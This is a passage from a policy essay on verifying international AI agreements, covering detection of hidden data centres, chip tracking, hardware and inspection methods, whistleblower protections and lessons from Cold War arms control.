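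This is too optimistic in two respects. The SS-23s in Eastern Europe were arguably a failure of the INF system. Baker also notes that nuclear materials are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive.

In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the policy researcher Akash Wasil and his colleagues used a wider set of cases that included the BWC, and cited the Soviet program as a reason not to rely on what governments report about themselves. A companion paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), listed ten methods and grouped them by the access they need, such as satellites, which need no permission, and inspectors, who do. Both papers are surveys, and neither establishes how small a violation each method could detect.

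### Finding data centres from outside

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how easily hidden data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, can be detected at different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test the paper cites, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

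Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would also need records from local utilities, and a government hiding a site would be unlikely to hand those records over.

How much this matters depends on the limit that governments choose. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations. One sets the ceiling at 10²⁴, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, 10,000 chips manage:

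10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds = about 3.5 × 10²³ calculations a day

| Chips at the hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A lower ceiling might be safer if everyone obeyed it, but it would be much harder to verify. A violator could break the lowest ceiling by running 1,000 chips for a month in a building that looks like a supermarket. Breaking the highest within a year would require a site almost as conspicuous as the Krasnoyarsk radar.

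These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although intelligence agencies may have better methods than researchers using public sources. Present success in finding data centres is also a poor guide to finding hidden ones, because owners now have little reason to hide them. Amrom Katz made the same argument about Soviet missiles. The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to find large sites, which held only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Treaty inspectors would also have to find smaller sites, which Epoch AI was not looking for.

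### Following the chips

New chips are easier to track than buildings. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record each chip's serial number before it left and follow the chip to a monitored data centre, much as inspectors counted missile stages under the INF Treaty.

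Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, which would still leave around a million unaccounted for. These are probably scattered among many owners, but they are ten times as many as the chips at the largest hidden site in the table above, so a treaty could not rely on a register of new chips alone.

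### Checking what a data centre is doing

Finding a data centre does not show whether its use breaks an agreement. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors at Soviet vaccine plants had the same problem with fermenters, which can be used to make vaccines or biological weapons. But a computer, unlike a fermenter, can leave a detailed record of its work that inspectors can check.

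Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the fullest technical account of how to use such records. They propose six methods, or "layers", three of which depend on equipment:

- **Security features in the chips** could record what the chips do.
- **Network taps** could copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the work the operator declared.
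- **Sensors** could measure power use and other physical signals, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place.

As a second check alongside the sensors, a developer would save copies of its model during training. Inspectors would choose a stretch of the run and repeat it on a computer both sides trusted. If they got the same result, that would show the declared work was real. The inspectors would then add up all the declared work and compare it with the total estimated from the sensor data.

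The comparison would have to be precise. A data centre with 10,000 chips supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors could account for only 90 per cent, the missing 720,000 chip-hours would equal 1,000 chips running all month, enough to exceed the lowest ceiling in the table.

None of the equipment-based methods is ready for use against a government that wants to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress, and the chips may come from a supplier that one side does not trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals for international agreements depend on tools governments cannot yet rely on, including meters built into chips and mathematical proofs that a training run obeyed the rules. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) makes progress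 on part of the problem by describing a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, but it does not address how to find undeclared chips.

Inspectors could fill some of the gaps. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access to data centres can often replace technology that is not ready. Experience with the INF Treaty supports this, since its inspectors did much of their work by measuring and looking. But an inspector learns less from looking at a rack of chips than from looking at a missile, so AI inspectors would also need to see records and question staff.

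Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined verification rules in 33 treaties and recommended continuous monitoring, with inspections when something looks wrong. Unusual power use or chip purchases would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. Reluctance to make such accusations is the main reason that challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have gone unused. Automatic triggers would also produce false alarms, as the uncorrected seismic formula did for Soviet nuclear tests. Those false alarms lasted for years because nobody could measure an explosion at the site, whereas a quick visit could clear up most false alarms about a data centre.

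Staffing would be harder because international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Which limits would be easy to check

The Krasnoyarsk radar was huge and immobile, and it broke a rule about features that anyone could photograph. Biopreparat was spread over dozens of sites with believable civilian purposes. The things an AI agreement might limit would be harder to verify than the radar but easier than Biopreparat.

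| What the agreement limits | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factories for advanced chips | The radar | Few, enormous and slow to build |
| Data centres with 100,000 chips | The radar | Hard to hide, though their use is not visible |
| Training at one declared site | Between the two | Inspectors know where to look but must check the records |
| Training split among small sites | Biopreparat | Each site looks ordinary, and the link between them is data |
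| Research on better algorithms | Biopreparat | Needs few people and little equipment, and has many lawful uses |
| Possession of a finished model | Biopreparat | Anyone with access can copy the file |

Algorithm research is the hardest case to verify. An engineer who finds a way to train models with half as many chips may be trying to save money, but the same discovery would help someone evade a limit on chips. Like the BWC, a ban on such research would depend on its purpose, which inspectors could not determine by counting computers.

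Progress in algorithms also weakens limits on hardware. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold. Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 100,000 chips today and that this number falls as fast as the cost:

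| Rate of fall | After one year | After two years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | about 7,700 chips | about 590 chips | 11 months |
| 5-fold a year | 20,000 chips | 4,000 chips | 17 months |

The real fall is probably slower, because both estimates measure the price of using models rather than training them, and prices also fall as chips get cheaper and companies compete. But even a slower fall would eventually make the violation too small for satellites to detect reliably. Missile negotiators did not have this problem, because an SS-20 stayed about 16 metres long. Governments could lower the permitted number of chips each year, but they would then have to monitor many more sites.

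### Could insiders report in time?

People who work on a secret project could reveal what sensors cannot, including its purpose. Baker and colleagues' other three methods all rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider these methods the closest to ready because none needs new technology. How well the methods would work is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include whistleblower protections.

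Some laws already protect whistleblowers at AI companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing staff responsible for managing safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026.

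These laws help people who report a company to their own government, but they would do little for someone who learned that the government itself was breaking a treaty. Telling a foreign inspector might count as espionage. Russia arrested Vil Mirzayanov just for describing secret chemical work in the press. An AI treaty could require each member to make it legal to report violations to the treaty's inspectors, and other members could promise asylum. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such reports private and narrow, so that an employee could disclose a violation without revealing a model's design.

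Inspectors could also have a right to interview staff, which would spare employees the risk of coming forward first. In Resolution 1441 of November 2002, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview anyone in private, and to take interviewees and their families abroad for the interviews. Interviews are most useful when inspectors can check the answers. An engineer who does not know that a project is illegal can still say which computers she used in a given week, and inspectors can compare her answer with the power records. Jeanne Guillemin's team used the same approach in Sverdlovsk when it asked families where victims had worked. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

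The greatest weakness of relying on defectors is how long it can take for one to come forward. Biopreparat operated for about sixteen years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected. If it had an average of 20,000 employees, it produced one useful defector in 320,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 people would take 640 years to produce one. For an even chance of a report within a year, about one employee in 720 would have to come forward annually, more than 400 times the Biopreparat rate.

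The rate at which Soviet scientists spoke out is probably too low an estimate for freer countries, because they had almost no safe way to do it. An engineer in California can resign, hire a lawyer and speak to a journalist. The Soviet rate is a better guide to a secret military project in an authoritarian country, where a treaty would most need insiders to come forward. The calculation also assumes that each employee decides independently whether to speak out, but the same fear or patriotism may keep all of them quiet.

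An insider's report would need checking, because rewards and asylum also attract fabricators like Curveball. More than fourteen months passed between Pasechnik's defection and the first visit to Biopreparat. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so a similar delay could make an inspection pointless. The response to Iran is a better model. In 2002 an exile group exposed secret nuclear work there, and, as Wasil and colleagues recount, international inspectors followed up and found that Iran had broken its obligations. Insiders' reports can lead to inspections quickly enough only if inspectors already have the right to investigate them.

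### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two leading American AI companies began giving outsiders regular access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

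These evaluators may learn more about a company's work than any Western visitor learned about Biopreparat in two weeks. They can talk to staff repeatedly and notice when an explanation changes. The arrangements could also train people to know what a normal AI laboratory looks like, and William Patrick brought a similar familiarity with his own field to Ken Alibek's debriefings.

Voluntary evaluations are still very different from treaty inspections. The American inspectors at Votkinsk represented a rival government and had a legal right to be there, so when Soviet officials stopped them using their X-ray machine for ten days, Washington could record a breach. A company that restricts a voluntary evaluator has broken no international obligation, and other governments cannot tell whether it is hiding something or protecting a trade secret. China has no reason to treat an American organisation's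 report on an American company as proof that the United States is keeping an agreement. The evaluators also have no right to search for undisclosed government laboratories.

### Where the Soviet comparison breaks down

AI differs from germ weapons in ways that could make cheating easier to catch. Most importantly, training AI requires advanced chips, which don't multiply as germs do and can't feasibly be made in a secret factory today. Tracking the chip supply can therefore help verify limits on training, but not limits on finished models, because a model can be copied as easily as a culture of bacteria.

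Private companies also do most of the leading AI work. They compete for the same engineers, who carry knowledge between employers, and they tell investors about new data centres. Information did not get out of Biopreparat in these ways. But AI work could quickly become more secret if governments took over the most sensitive projects, and companies have their own reasons to keep inspectors out. Drug companies' fears about trade secrets helped to defeat the BWC protocol in 2001.

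The strongest argument against the comparison is that AI chips could record their own use. Reliable records would show inspectors what the chips had done in the past, whereas Soviet laboratories could remove evidence of their work before inspectors arrived. If the technology works, some uses of AI could become easier to verify than any biological program has been.

Other differences make AI harder to verify than Cold War weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that missile inspectors relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could confirm. No comparable measurement shows whether a model is dangerous. An inspector might prove that a company trained the model it declared and still be unable to show that the model was safe.

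The advantage from chips may not last either. Koopmanschap and Barten expect production to stay concentrated for the next few years. But Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips again in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was building its own supply chain, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Once China can make advanced chips in quantity, inspectors in Taiwan will no longer be able to count every advanced chip.
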